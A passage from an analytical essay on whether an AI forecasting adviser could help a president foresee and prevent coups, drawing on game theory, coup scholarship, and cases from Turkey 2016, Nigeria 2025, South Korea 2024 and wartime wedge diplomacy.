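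The president may want forecasts to steer events, but towards peace rather than towards making the forecasts accurate. A forecast of "90%" published every month would be wrong every month, but the threshold general would stay in barracks for as long as he believed it.

### Secret forecasts and visible precautions

She could instead keep the forecast to herself. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which have no effect on events. Secrecy keeps the forecast from being self-defeating only until she acts on it, for example by posting the tank commander abroad. That could alert the plotters, who sometimes strike early when they are exposed.

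How much the posting reveals depends on how often she makes such postings anyway. Suppose the generals think there is a 10% chance that she knows about the plot. If she knew, she would certainly post him abroad, and if she didn't, there would be a 5% chance of his being posted that month. After the posting, the chance that she knows is:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 69%

If she routinely moved half of her senior commanders at random, the figure would be only 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18%. So she can use chance too, but her commanders would then keep leaving units they had only just got to know.

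The adviser also has to forecast how the generals will react to whatever she does. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) suggests this approach for traffic, where a forecaster can model how drivers will respond to a prediction and include that response in the forecast. But traffic forecasters can watch drivers respond every day, while nobody has comparable data on how generals respond to a colleague's transfer.

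### Small circles, late decisions and standing orders

Plotters can also tell fewer people. If each person independently has a 5% chance of giving the plot away, a plot of fifty leaks about 92% of the time, a plot of ten about 40%, and a plot of three about 14%. But three generals can't seize a capital by themselves. If their colonels learn of the plan only on the night of the coup, some may refuse, so keeping the plot small makes the coup more likely to fail once it begins.

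Deciding late has a similar drawback. If the generals decide only on the evening they act, the adviser has no settled decision to discover beforehand, but it may still be able to forecast what would prompt them, such as a court ruling or a dismissal. Deciding later also leaves the generals less time to coordinate, unless their forces are already on alert, which the adviser might notice.

Standing orders differ because leaders make the decision early and someone else carries it out. In the war that began in early 2026, Iran used what Small Wars Journal (2026) calls "Mosaic Defense", in which regional units can operate without higher command. These units kept fighting after strikes aimed at Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and senior commanders. The broadcaster RFE/RL reports that the Revolutionary Guards, which are central to this system, have a separate headquarters and chain of command in each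 of Iran's 31 provinces. On 1 March, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said that units were acting on general instructions given in advance.

An adviser who knew what everyone in Tehran was thinking that day would have learned little about what a cut-off provincial commander would do next, and persuading Tehran might not have stopped him. But Iran's own government also lost some control. According to The Soufan Center (2026), Araghchi blamed strikes on Oman on a mistake by autonomous units that could not be reached directly. He had an obvious reason to say this, since it excused the government, but such mistakes are a real danger in any system that operates without orders from the top.

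Generals could adopt a small version of this, such as "if any of us is arrested, the others move at once." The adviser may discover such a rule more easily than a last-minute decision, because the officers who must carry it out have to know it in advance. Once the adviser knows the rule, it can predict unusually well what would follow an arrest, but the president may learn only that arresting anyone would start the coup.

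Being predictable can then help the generals. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is worst for both. If one driver knows that the other can predict him perfectly, he can safely refuse to swerve, because the predictor will foresee this and swerve. In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, Brams calls this the "paradox of omniscience" and finds it in six of the 78 distinct games in which two players each have two choices and rank the four outcomes. Similarly, generals who demand control of the defence budget may be bolder because they know the president won't misread their resolve.

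Brams thinks the predictor can escape if the players can make further moves and countermoves. Jeff Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, denies that this resolves the paradox for normal games, in which each side chooses a strategy once. The president would usually have more than one move. She could also commit herself first, perhaps by having parliament forbid the concession by law before the generals demand it. Foresight would help her see that she needs the law, but she would be protected because she could not give way.

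### When the generals have advisers too

If the generals have an adviser as capable as the president's, there is a good case that the two cancel out, at least in contests like matching pennies. The generals can describe a plan to their own system, ask how it would look to the president's, and revise it until it seems innocent. If both sides use the same model, this test could be quite accurate.

But two sides with equally good models can still have different information. The president may have payrolls, fuel records and informants' reports, while the generals know their own plan and probably know the army better than she does. Their system can't predict how hers will assess a plan without information about what data hers has. They also need a system that won't report them, and a general who types his plan into a commercial service has revealed it to one more party.

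In some conflicts, unlike in matching pennies, both sides can gain. Brams suggests that cooperation in an arms race might be stable if the two rivals can predict each other. Suppose each side scores 4 if it arms alone, 3 if neither arms, 2 if both arm and 1 if only the other arms. If its rival predicts its choice correctly with probability q and responds in kind, a side scores on average 3q + (1 − q) by not arming and 2q + 4(1 − q) by arming. Not arming is better when q is above 0.75.

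The weak point is the assumption that a side that foresees restraint will respond in kind. It can score 4 by arming instead, so it needs a reason to hold back, such as expecting to meet the same rival again. Still, equally capable advisers could prevent some fights that begin because each side misjudges the other, even though neither side gains an advantage in uncovering secret plots.

A lead of several months would probably add little to average forecasting accuracy. Going by the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, six months would improve a ForecastBench score by only about 0.008. In a single rare plot, the extra skill might be enough to expose the three generals, or it might not help at all in predicting a date that they choose by tossing a coin.

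A six-month lead is longer than the six weeks in which the generals plan to act, but much shorter than the decade for which the president hopes to stay dominant. Rivals who expect to catch up can wait and say little until they do, while those who expect her lead to grow have a reason to move sooner. If she uses the lead only to dodge plots, the extra protection ends when her rivals catch up. Some of the benefit could last if she uses the lead to divide command of the capital's garrison among officers who distrust one another.

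## Stopping a coup before it begins

Dividing command of the garrison would help the president because a coup depends on what officers expect of one another. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a *coordination game*, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing and has to guess what that will be. He argues that coups have little in common with battles, which the stronger side wins, or elections, which the more popular side wins. An officer who wakes to find tanks in the street mainly wants to avoid ending up on the losing side, whatever he thinks of the president.

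Plotters therefore try to make success look certain. According to Sutton's (2016) review of Singh's book *Seizing Power*, Singh calls this "making a fact". Plotters bluff senior officers into thinking that most of the army has already joined, and if enough officers believe it, it becomes true. This would explain why plotters so often seize the radio station first. It would also help explain why coups usually kill few people, since officers told Singh that they were unwilling to sacrifice their men to a lost cause.

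Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* reports that 80% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa, 67% in Latin America and 50% in Asia had at least one coup attempt between 1950 and 2000. Singh, whose data cover attempts worldwide in that period, also drew on hundreds of hours of interviews to study seven attempts in Ghana. He found that higher-ranking plotters succeed more often, and that coups are more likely to succeed where earlier ones did. He thinks rank matters because officers readily believe a top general who says the army has taken over, whereas a junior officer has to convince them.

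Both findings have other possible explanations. Sutton points out that a general may succeed because he commands more troops, whatever anyone believes. The political scientist Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, objects that Singh's account of a 1967 attempt in Ghana undercuts his argument, because the plotters controlled the messages but loyal mid-level officers arrested them anyway. She finds his chapter on August 1991 more convincing, because the Soviet coup failed despite the top officers' support, which is hard to explain by rank or firepower.

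This dispute matters a great deal to a president who commands no troops. If Singh is right, the president can weaken a coup by changing what officers expect, and an adviser could help her. If coups are instead small battles, she has far fewer ways to weaken one.

### When an officer joins

Suppose an officer gains 1 if he joins a coup that succeeds, loses 3 if he joins one that fails, and gets 0 by staying out. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, joining is worth on average:

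p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

This is above zero only when p is above 0.75, so he joins only if he puts the chance of success above 75%.

At 80%, joining is worth 0.2 to him. Suppose the president credibly discloses that the garrison in the capital will not move, and his estimate falls to 70%. Joining is then worth −0.2, so he stays out. If the other officers are in the same position, the plot is over. If only some of them are, each one who drops out still lowers the chance of success for the rest.

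The disclosure works best if it is *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If the president tells the officer privately, he may believe her but think that his colleagues haven't heard and will still join the coup. If the garrison's commander announces it on television, the officer knows that his colleagues have heard it too.

But a plotter whom the president has already identified loses 3 by doing nothing if he expects certain punishment. Striking is still worth 4p − 3, which is better than −3 at any chance of success above zero. So a president who exposes a plot without stopping it may face a coup at odds the plotters would have rejected before they were exposed.

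An amnesty that the plotter fully believes brings the value of staying out back to 0 and restores the 75% threshold. Most real cases are somewhere in between. If he thinks there is a chance q that he will be punished, with the same loss of 3, even though he stays out, he joins when:

p > 0.75 × (1 − q)

| Chance of punishment if he stays out | Chance of success above which he joins |
|---|---|
| 0% | 75% |
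| 7% | about 70% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 0% |

The second row shows how easily a disclosure can backfire. Telling the officer "We know about the plot" lowers his estimate of its success, but it also makes him fear arrest even if he stays out. If his estimate falls from 80% to 70%, he still joins if he now sees more than about a 7% chance of being punished for a plot he has abandoned, up from zero. To stop him, the president would have to make him about 93% sure that an amnesty would hold, and officers have good reason to doubt amnesties from a leader who will be stronger next year. She needs less trust if the disclosure does more damage to the plot. If it cuts his estimate to 30%, he stays out as long as he thinks the amnesty is at least 40% likely to hold.

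Real plotters may be less cautious than this officer. In *When Coups Win*, Capozza (2026) argues that plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk, so the success rate of coups reflects how plotters weigh risk against reward. He puts that rate near one half. In the example, a 50% threshold means that the officer would gain about as much from success as he would lose from failure. The president would then have to push the estimate below 50%, which would take a much more damaging disclosure.

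### Turkey, 2016

The attempted coup in Turkey on 15 July 2016 shows that exposing a plot can have opposite effects. *The Night That Shook a Nation* (Kilford, 2018) reports that the plotters meant to begin at 3 a.m. on Saturday 16 July, when most people would be asleep, and to seize President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan at his holiday hotel. At 2:20 p.m. on Friday, an army major, Osman Karaca, arrived at the headquarters of the national intelligence agency and revealed the plot.

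The agency's head, Hakan Fidan, was in the office of the chief of the general staff, Hulusi Akar, by 6:30 p.m. They decided not to warn the president yet in case it was a false alarm. As a precaution, Akar grounded military aircraft. Hürriyet Daily News' *Intelligence failure in the coup attempt?* adds that he ordered tanks and troops across the country to stay where they were. According to the paper's security sources, the plotters realized from the order that they might soon be arrested, and they moved the start forward by six hours, to 9 p.m. Al-Monitor (2016) also reports that they chose to start early rather than call off the coup.

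This matches the example's prediction about exposed plotters. The order made arrest likely but left the plotters free to act for several more hours.

The early start also did much to defeat the plotters, and Kilford considers it the most important reason the coup failed. Ordinary people were still awake, and soldiers in Istanbul got stuck in Friday-night traffic. Some of the coup's supporters reacted slowly, and others waited to see who would win. Commandos reached Erdoğan's hotel at 3 a.m., the time originally planned, long after he had left.

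Both sides spent much of the night trying to shape what people expected to happen. The plotters took Akar hostage and sent orders through the General Staff's own message system, which, according to *Turkey's Failed Coup*, gave the impression that the whole high command supported them. That impression didn't last. At 12:26 a.m. Erdoğan appeared on CNN Türk by video call and asked people to go into the streets. About half an hour later, General Ümit Dündar, who commanded the First Army in Istanbul, said on television that the General Staff was not behind the coup.

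Rabinowitz treats Turkey's failed coup as evidence against Singh, because soldiers captured the state broadcaster and CNN Türk and still lost. But by Kilford's timeline, soldiers reached CNN Türk's Istanbul building only at 3 a.m., after Erdoğan had spoken through the channel's Ankara studio. The case therefore seems to fit Singh fairly well, since holding one station doesn't make a coup's success look settled while the president is speaking on another.

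Loyal forces also did much to defeat the coup. The special forces commander ordered a sergeant to shoot the general who was trying to take over his headquarters. Loyal aircraft bombed the runways that the plotters' jets were using. About 250 civilians died. The informer's warning spoiled the plan, but it might only have given Erdoğan time to escape if no one in the army had been willing to fight for him.

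Some of this account is uncertain. DW's *Questions abound, one year after Turkey's coup that wasn't* (2017) notes that neither Fidan nor Akar testified in person to the parliamentary inquiry, and no one has explained why the president learned of the danger so late. Both men had reason to present their decisions from that afternoon in a good light.

The government had also received vaguer warnings. In 2015, staff officers told Akar's predecessor that a faction might attempt a coup, but he had no firm proof and didn't investigate. By the following summer, many officers expected the army's August promotion board to purge suspected followers of Fethullah Gülen, an exiled cleric. The government blames Gülen for the coup, but he denied involvement. Kilford thinks the expected purge helped push the plotters to act. If so, the government's suspicions were largely correct, but by leading officers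 to expect a purge, they gave the plotters a reason to act before the board met.

### Nigeria, 2025

Nigeria's security services stopped an alleged plot in September 2025 before it began. Premium Times, a Nigerian newspaper, reports that an officer who knew about the plan told the army chief, Olufemi Oluyede, because he feared that keeping quiet would make him an accessory to treason. In the example, an officer who stays out gets 0, but this officer thought that staying out silently could leave him much worse off, and informing was safer than joining.

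At about the same time, the State Security Service learned of the plotting from its own sources. The two independent warnings made a false alarm unlikely, which may be why the army and the Service felt able to arrest people so quickly. They made most of the first arrests on 30 September, while President Bola Tinubu was travelling, and he learned of the plot only afterwards.

Anticipating what one man wanted seems to have helped with the arrests. Premium Times' *Coup Series Round-Up* (2026), based on about 7,400 pages of investigation records, describes the alleged leader as a colonel, Mohammed Ma'aji, who had twice failed to become a brigadier general. He told investigators that this disappointment contributed to his decision, though he also blamed corruption, insecurity and the treatment of soldiers. He said Oluyede summoned him to discuss his promotion and that he walked into the barracks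 expecting good news.

The authorities could perhaps have defused the plot by promoting Ma'aji a year earlier, though no one can know. But a government that promotes officers because they might rebel gives other officers a reason to look dangerous. The plot might also have collapsed on its own, since another participant had already dismissed Ma'aji as a "joker" who couldn't deliver the logistics. If the authorities use a promotion as bait, the next discontented officer who receives a genuine offer may suspect another trap.

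The informer's warning was useful because Oluyede was loyal and had people who would carry out arrests. Without such a recipient, a warning can fail. In Turkey in 1957, another major, Samet Kuşçu, reported a plot to his superiors. Kilford recounts that a military court sent Kuşçu to prison and acquitted the eight officers tried with him, all of whom took part in the 1960 coup that overthrew the government. In 2016, Karaca instead bypassed his own chain of command.

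For months, Nigeria's military denied that officers had plotted to overthrow the government. It first called the case indiscipline, then a routine internal matter, and admitted the plot only in January 2026. By then, many Nigerians had dismissed the story as a ruse.

Governments also announce plots that outsiders can't verify. Africanews reports that in January 2026, officials in Burkina Faso said they had foiled a plan to assassinate the country's military ruler, Ibrahim Traoré, and other leaders. The evidence came from the government and from security officials quoted by a pro-government broadcaster. The announcement was the latest in a series of such claims since Traoré took power in 2022. The plot may have been real, but a ruler can also gain from announcing an invented one, since it can justify arrests and lead officers to think that plotters always get caught.

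No one can count how many coups good intelligence has prevented, because some governments hide real plots and others may invent them. This makes it hard to measure how well foresight works. It also makes it hard to train an adviser, which would have plenty of information about coups that began but little reliable information about those that were prevented.

### South Korea, 2024

The South Korean case was a self-coup, so the president's opponents were the ones who needed the warning. In August 2024 Kim Min-seok, an opposition lawmaker, said he had good reason to believe President Yoon Suk Yeol's government was preparing to declare martial law. He and his colleagues cited a recent shake-up of the defence leadership. The Korea Policy Institute, an advocacy group, says Yoon had moved aside a defence minister who opposed martial law and nominated one who supported it.

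Few people believed the warning. Han Dong-hoon, the ruling party's leader, asked for "even a shred of evidence", according to The Korea Times (2024). Daum News' *Democratic Party fans claims Yoon is planning martial rule* (2024) called the claims unsupported. The Quincy Institute's *South Koreans Know What Dictatorship Looks Like* recalls that even Yoon's fiercest critics were sceptical. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* finds this doubt reasonable, because the country looked like a well-established democracy and such accusations are common in party politics.

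Yoon declared martial law at 10:23 p.m. on 3 December. Lee (2024), in *Yoon's Failed Political Coup and South Korea's Mounting Crisis*, says the decree lasted only three hours. Lawmakers hurried to the National Assembly, some climbing over its fence, and voted 190 to 0 to demand an end to martial law. Soldiers had entered the building but didn't stop the vote. The constitution obliges the president to comply with such a vote.

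The forecast was right about the danger but did not prevent the attempt. Few people believed it, so it probably did little to change Yoon's view of his chances or of what would happen to him if he failed. It may have helped some lawmakers understand what was happening and move faster that night, but they were able to end martial law because they already had the legal power to do so and could reach the chamber to use it.

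Two days after the declaration, Kim said he was "100 percent certain" that Yoon would try again, according to The Korea Times' *Lawmaker says he's '100 percent certain' of second martial law declaration* (2024). This time many people were ready to listen, but no second declaration came. One striking success is not enough to show that a forecaster is reliable.

### When purges provoke coups

In all three cases, someone had evidence of a particular plan. More often, a leader has only suspicions and wants to remove dangerous officers before they form a plan. *Purging Militaries* presents a dataset of 1,007 military purges in 116 authoritarian countries between 1965 and 2005.

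*Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth, 2016) gives several examples of leaders who provoked a coup by trying to prevent one. In Uganda, President Milton Obote tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin, who overthrew him in 1971. In Pakistan, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, in 1999 while Musharraf was abroad. Officers loyal to Musharraf ignored the replacement, and within 17 hours the army had taken over key state buildings and arrested Sharif.

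In Sudduth's model of this danger, officers compare their chance of a successful coup now with their chance later. Suppose they have a 20% chance today and expect 40% next year. They still do better by waiting if a purge would reduce next year's chance to 25%, but they do better by striking at once if it would reduce that chance to 10%. If their chance is 40% both now and next year, any purge that weakens them gives them a reason to strike before it takes effect.

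A dictator should therefore purge when officers are temporarily weak. This reverses the common view that dictators purge most when the threat of a coup is high. Sudduth tested the prediction on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003, and found purges in 320 of 3,200 leader-years. Dictators purged more often when their estimated coup risk was below the usual level for their country.

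Leaders who had come to power in a coup were especially likely to purge in their first few years. Sudduth argues that a successful coup has just shown everyone that enough armed men support the new leader, so officers who dislike him doubt that others would join them. Leaders who had come to power in other ways purged least at the start, when their risk of a coup was highest.

These findings are awkward for the president, even though her country may not be a dictatorship. Her adviser warns her when the danger is high, which is when dismissing the generals is most likely to make them strike. As with officers' pay, past cases could also mislead the adviser. If leaders mostly purge when they are fairly safe, the many purges that passed quietly are poor evidence of what would happen to a leader who had just uncovered a plot. Foresight might be more useful in quiet years, when the adviser could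 tell her that she can reorganise the army without much risk.

Accuracy also matters, because Capozza's model implies that selective terror protects regimes while indiscriminate terror brings them down. The threshold formula suggests one reason. If only plotters seem to be arrested, a loyal officer has nothing to fear by staying out of a coup, and his threshold stays at 75%. If arrests look random and every officer thinks he has a 20% chance of being next, every threshold falls to 60%, even among officers who had never thought of joining a coup. A better adviser would make fewer mistakes, but officers also have to see that those arrested were plotters, and they may not if the evidence is secret.

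### Making coups harder to organise

Leaders can also arrange their armed forces so that no group of officers is confident a coup would succeed. Political scientists call this *coup-proofing*. Quinlivan's *Coup-proofing* (1999) examines how the governments of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria did it. They relied on groups with special ties of loyalty, built armed forces parallel to the regular army, set up internal security agencies, and funded all of this generously. They also encouraged technical skill in the regular army.

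Most of these measures make it harder for plotters to coordinate. A general who controls the army can't credibly claim that the coup's outcome is settled while a separate force, with its own commanders, has yet to choose a side. An adviser could help design such a system, but it would still consist largely of armed men whom the ruler trusts. A president without such a force would have to build one, and the generals would see her doing it.

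The evidence on preventing coups is mixed. Albrecht and Eibl (2018), who studied the Middle East and North Africa, find that the best way to prevent a coup depends on whether the plotters are elite officers or lower-ranking combat officers, because the two groups have different incentives and opportunities. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the same region from 1950 to 2013, finds that coups became less frequent but that long-serving rulers remained at considerable risk. In its account, coup-proofing delays coups but does not remove officers' general propensity to attempt them. That delay benefits the president, but it is much less than the lasting dominance in the original claim.

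A ruler might do better by giving her generals less reason to rebel. In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) re-examine an old worry that an army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow her. They point out that a general who seizes power inherits the ruler's enemies. In their model, he has to win the coup and then defeat whatever outside threat the state faces, while a loyal general only has to defeat the threat.

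Suppose a potential plotter values total power at 1 and his present position at 0.5. Attempting a coup would do him 0.1 of harm, and it would succeed 80% of the time. If he has a 90% chance of defeating the outside threat, a coup is worth 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.62 and loyalty is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so he rebels. If he has only a 30% chance of defeating the threat, a coup is worth 0.14 and loyalty 0.15, so he stays loyal because he would probably lose any power he seized.

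McMahon and Slantchev conclude that a ruler who knows how serious a threat is can always find a combination of rewards and resources that keeps her general loyal, though this sometimes means a weaker army. This can fail when the general knows more about the threat than she does. If she overestimates it, she may give him more troops than he needs, and he can use them against her.

This suggests that the adviser could help prevent a coup even if it is poor at detecting plots. If it could assess the threat from foreign armies and rebel groups as well as the general staff can, the president could set the army's budget with much less risk of tempting the generals to seize power.

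However, the model assumes that a loyal general will fight the outside threat. Paine (2022) replies that the general could instead get rid of the ruler without a coup, by staying in barracks while a popular uprising or a rebellion succeeds. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so their officers may have little reason to save the ruler.

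## Splitting a hostile coalition

A president may not have to satisfy all her rivals. It could be enough to win over one whom the others can't do without. For example, three generals may be able to seize the capital only if they act together. Similarly, an army that stays in its barracks during an uprising endangers her only because other people are in the streets.

Scholars of international politics call this a *wedge strategy*. Crawford (2011), in *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, uses the term for a state's efforts to prevent a hostile alliance or break up an existing one. He argues that the wedge strategies most likely to matter use "selective accommodation", which means making concessions to one potential enemy to isolate another.

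Most of the evidence is about states rather than plotters. A foreign ministry can openly receive an offer from a hostile power, but a general who admits he could be bought off also admits to plotting.

### Concessions and pressure

Spain stayed out of the Second World War, although in 1940 it looked like a natural ally for Germany. Its dictator, Francisco Franco, was ideologically close to the Axis powers and in their debt, and with German help he might have taken Gibraltar and parts of Morocco. Crawford (2008), in *Wedge Strategy, Balancing, and the Deviant Case of Spain, 1940–41*, concludes that British concessions were a necessary cause of Spain staying out.

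Britain could supply what Spain most needed. *Building an Empire and Bringing about a Famine* quotes David Eccles, an economic adviser at the British embassy in Madrid, who thought Franco would soon learn that the British Commonwealth could offer him wheat, oil and cotton and Germany couldn't. Britain proposed up to £2 million in extra credits by the end of March 1941, according to a British note in the U.S. State Department's published records. It would ration the supplies so that Spain could not build up stocks, and would cut them off if Spanish policy changed. Franco therefore couldn't collect the whole reward and then join Germany.

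Britain also paid people inside the regime. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *‘Slippery Sam’*, at least 30 prominent figures received money, including the minister of war, the foreign minister and Franco's brother. Churchill Archive's *Britain Churchill and Spain in WWII* says the bribes to generals were meant to separate them from the regime's more fascist wing.

It is hard to tell how much difference any of this made. Spain's cities were starving, so Franco had good reason to avoid a war whatever Britain offered, and some of the men who took the money may already have opposed joining the war. The food was also partly relief from the Allied blockade, which Britain helped enforce and which made Spain's famine worse, so a client without a navy could not have made the same offer.

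In return, Britain asked Franco only to stay out of the war. *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies* (Wallsh, Taffer and Gorenburg, 2022) reports Crawford's view that concessions work best when their aims are modest and they reinforce what the other side is already doing. Similarly, the president would probably find it easier to get one general to stay home on the night of the coup than to get him to fight the other two.

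Britain tried concessions on Italy too, in the late 1930s, but they failed. Italy signed an alliance with Germany in May 1939 and entered the war in June 1940. Crawford (2022), in *The Power to Divide*, argues that a state's own alliances can hinder a wedge strategy, and Italy seems to be an example. Much of what Mussolini wanted in the Mediterranean belonged to Britain's ally France, so Germany could support his claims without losing anything, while Britain could not. Better information might not have helped. *Italy Through the Looking Glass*, a thesis on British policy, finds that intelligence had little influence on that policy and that officials kept looking to Italy out of habit, even after they no longer hoped to revive the old friendship.

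Pressure can also fail by pushing the members of a coalition closer together. In April 1904 Britain and France settled their colonial disputes in the Entente Cordiale, under which Britain recognised French interests in Morocco. Germany wanted to show France that it could not rely on British support. In March 1905 Kaiser Wilhelm II landed at Tangier and spoke in favour of Moroccan independence.

According to Wallsh and colleagues, Germany's attempt to split the Entente worked at first. Britain didn't want to risk a war over Morocco, and the French prime minister, Maurice Rouvier, dismissed his foreign minister and offered Germany direct talks. Germany refused and insisted on an international conference, which alarmed Britain. France used the time to secure support from Britain, Russia, Italy and Spain with side payments. The conference, which opened in January 1906, ended in France's favour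 and strengthened the Entente.

Yasuhiro Izumikawa (2013) disagrees with Crawford and argues that pressure can work as well as concessions. One of his examples is the American decision in 1953 to continue an economic embargo on China. The embargo led China to ask the Soviet Union for more help when the Soviet government was struggling to meet needs at home, which added to the friction that later split the two countries. Pressure of this kind makes one member of a coalition demand more help from another. The president might try it by cutting the army's budget so that the generals quarrel over what remains, but the cut might instead unite them in removing her.

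Wallsh and colleagues compared nine attempts to divide an alliance or prevent one. The two clear successes involved rewards: Russia's arms sales to Turkey between 2016 and 2019, and American diplomacy towards Egypt in the 1970s. Four attempts relied entirely on threats or on interference in the target's domestic politics. All failed, and three strengthened the alliance they were meant to weaken.

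Nine cases are too few to settle the dispute, especially since China and Russia often turned to threats after rewards had failed, so threats may have been used on the harder targets. Wallsh and colleagues put more weight on what Izumikawa calls *reward power*, the ability to provide what the other side wants most. Egypt most wanted the return of the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had occupied since 1967. The United States, unlike the Soviet Union, could press Israel to withdraw.

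### When a splitting offer always exists

A simple game suggests that a good enough adviser could always find a way to split a coalition. Suppose that the president and two generals, A and B, have to divide 100 units of power by majority vote, so that any two of them can impose a division on the third. The generals start by agreeing to take 50 each. The bargaining could then go like this:

| Offer | President | General A | General B |
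|---|---|---|---|
| A and B agree to split everything | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| The president offers B 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| A offers B 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| The president offers A 40 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| B offers A 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Each new deal is better for both of the people who make it, yet after four offers they are back where they started.

No other division would have ended the bargaining. Any two players can take 100 by themselves, so a deal is unbreakable only if every pair already has at least 100. The totals for the three pairs would then add up to at least 300. That sum counts each player's share twice, so the three shares would have to come to at least 150, but there are only 100 units to divide. Game theorists call the set of unbreakable deals the *core*, and in this game the core is empty.

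This helps the president while she is outside the winning pair, because some offer will always split the generals, but it hurts her once she joins the pair. In the table, her agreement with B lasts only until A makes a higher bid, and A needs no special foresight to do that. Her adviser would help most by judging when the bargaining will stop, so that she can make the last offer.

*Rational Instability in the Natural Coalition Forming* (2012) models similar cycles among countries, with England, Spain and France as one historical example. It concludes that reaching a stable coalition requires a lot of computing power and complete information. The president's adviser would have the computing power but would probably lack complete information.

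The core is empty here partly because a general gains as much by allying with the president as with the other general. Suppose instead that the two generals together can still take 100, but the president and one general can secure only 40 because the rest of the army would resist them. She could then offer B at most 40, less than the 50 he gets from an even split with the other general. To break that split, she and one general would have to be able to secure more than 50. A president who commands no troops may be unable to do that, and then even a better adviser couldn't find an offer that would divide the generals.

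### Why a general may refuse a better offer

The voting game also assumes that the winners keep what they win. In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin study what happens when the winners can later turn on one another and no one can enforce a promise.

Suppose three members of a junta have strengths of 3, 4 and 5. Any two can remove the third, since even the weakest pair has a strength of 7 against 5. But whichever two remain, the stronger can then remove the weaker:

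- If 3 and 4 remove 5, then 4 can remove 3.
- If 3 and 5 remove 4, then 5 can remove 3.
- If 4 and 5 remove 3, then 5 can remove 4.

Every plot therefore needs the help of someone who would be the next victim. If he sees this, he refuses, and all three stay. A more generous offer makes no difference, because member 5 could promise 3 nearly everything they take from 4, then take it all back once 4 was gone.

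The same reasoning works against a dominant client. Add a client with a strength of 10 to the original three, who have a combined strength of 12. The three can remove her together, and they are safe from one another afterwards because none of them is stronger than the other two combined. She needs to win over at least one of them, but anyone who helps her remove the rest will be left with a far stronger partner. Even if two of them join her against the third, she is stronger than those two combined. Her strength gives the three a reason to stay united, and if that reason is sound, her adviser can't argue them out of it.

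A weaker client does better. If her strength is 2, she can join 3 and 4 against 5. Together they have 9 of the total strength of 14, and none of them outweighs the other two. If the winners share power in proportion to their strength, member 4 gets 4/9 of it, or 44%, compared with 33% in the old group, and member 3 gets 33% instead of 25%. Both can accept her offer without expecting to be the next target. On this model, splitting a coalition is easiest for a client who is useful to its members but not a threat to them, so the model gives little support to the claim that splitting can protect a client who already dominates.

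Real leaders don't always look this far ahead. Crawford's main example of an aggressor dividing its enemies is Germany's agreement with the Soviet Union in August 1939. Hitler gave Stalin territory in eastern Europe, which kept the Soviet Union from joining Britain and France. Germany then defeated France and, in June 1941, invaded the Soviet Union. Under the model, a weaker partner should refuse an offer like Hitler's. Stalin may have accepted because he misjudged Hitler, or because he thought land and two years to prepare were worth the risk.

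The president's adviser could still look for a general who is short-sighted or would be content with two good years. But it would have trouble finding one if the generals had their own adviser, since any competent system could show them that the president would no longer need B once A was gone.

### What foresight could add

An adviser could help a client choose whom to approach. Britain paid at least 30 people in Spain, some of whom probably had little influence on whether Spain went to war. An adviser that knew which of them Franco listened to might have told Britain to pay only three. The president has more to gain from this knowledge, because any general she approaches by mistake can warn the others.

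The president would also save money if she knew a general's price. Suppose B will leave the plot for anything above 55, but she knows only that his price is between 50 and 80. To be sure he leaves, she has to offer about 80. If her adviser can tell her the exact figure, she can offer 56 and keep 44 instead of 20.

However, the lowest offer that would win B over is also the easiest for A to beat. If she offers B 56, A can win him back with 57 and still keep 43, but if she offers 80, A has to offer 81 and keeps only 19. The low offer makes sense only if A won't hear of it in time to reply, so an adviser that knows the least B will accept also has to know how quickly A will find out.

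Timing mattered in both Morocco and Egypt. Germany's best chance came when Rouvier offered direct talks, but it did not accept. An adviser able to forecast how Britain would react to a conference could have told the Kaiser to take the offer. In the early 1970s, the United States turned down requests for help from Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat. It became more accommodating only after Israel had turned back Egypt's attack in the 1973 war. By then, Egypt had failed to win back the Sinai with Soviet weapons, and the American offer was worth more to Sadat.

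The right moment looks obvious in these cases because we know how they ended. In 1905 German officials could have thought that a prime minister who had just dismissed his foreign minister would give up more if they kept pushing. Picking the moment requires conditional forecasts, which AI systems have so far made less well than ordinary forecasts.

Some coalitions also have no member worth approaching. Yin and Papa argue in *Designing Wedge Strategies* that what makes wedge strategies effective needs rethinking now that the United States faces alignments such as BRICS, a loose grouping that includes China and Russia. The president would have a similar problem with a leaderless uprising, since winning over any one protester would barely shrink the crowd.

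### What each split does to later offers

Rivals will also judge an offer by what happened to the people who accepted earlier ones. Suppose B expects 50 from staying with A, and would get nothing if he joined the president and she later dropped him. If he thinks she will keep her word with probability k, he needs an offer of more than 50/k:

| Chance that she keeps her word | Offer B needs |
|---|---|
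| 100% | more than 50 |
| 90% | more than about 56 |
| 70% | more than about 71 |
| 50% | more than 100 |

If B thinks she is at most 50% likely to keep her word, no offer out of the 100 is enough. The table somewhat overstates her difficulty, because it treats B's 50 as certain when the plot might fail. But it shows how a client who wins over one rival with a small offer and then discards him can weaken her position in every later negotiation. An adviser judged only on the present crisis might still recommend this.

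Keeping every promise also creates a problem, because paying off generals, like promoting discontented officers, rewards people for looking dangerous. She could try to keep the payments secret, but then her record of keeping promises would not reassure the next general.

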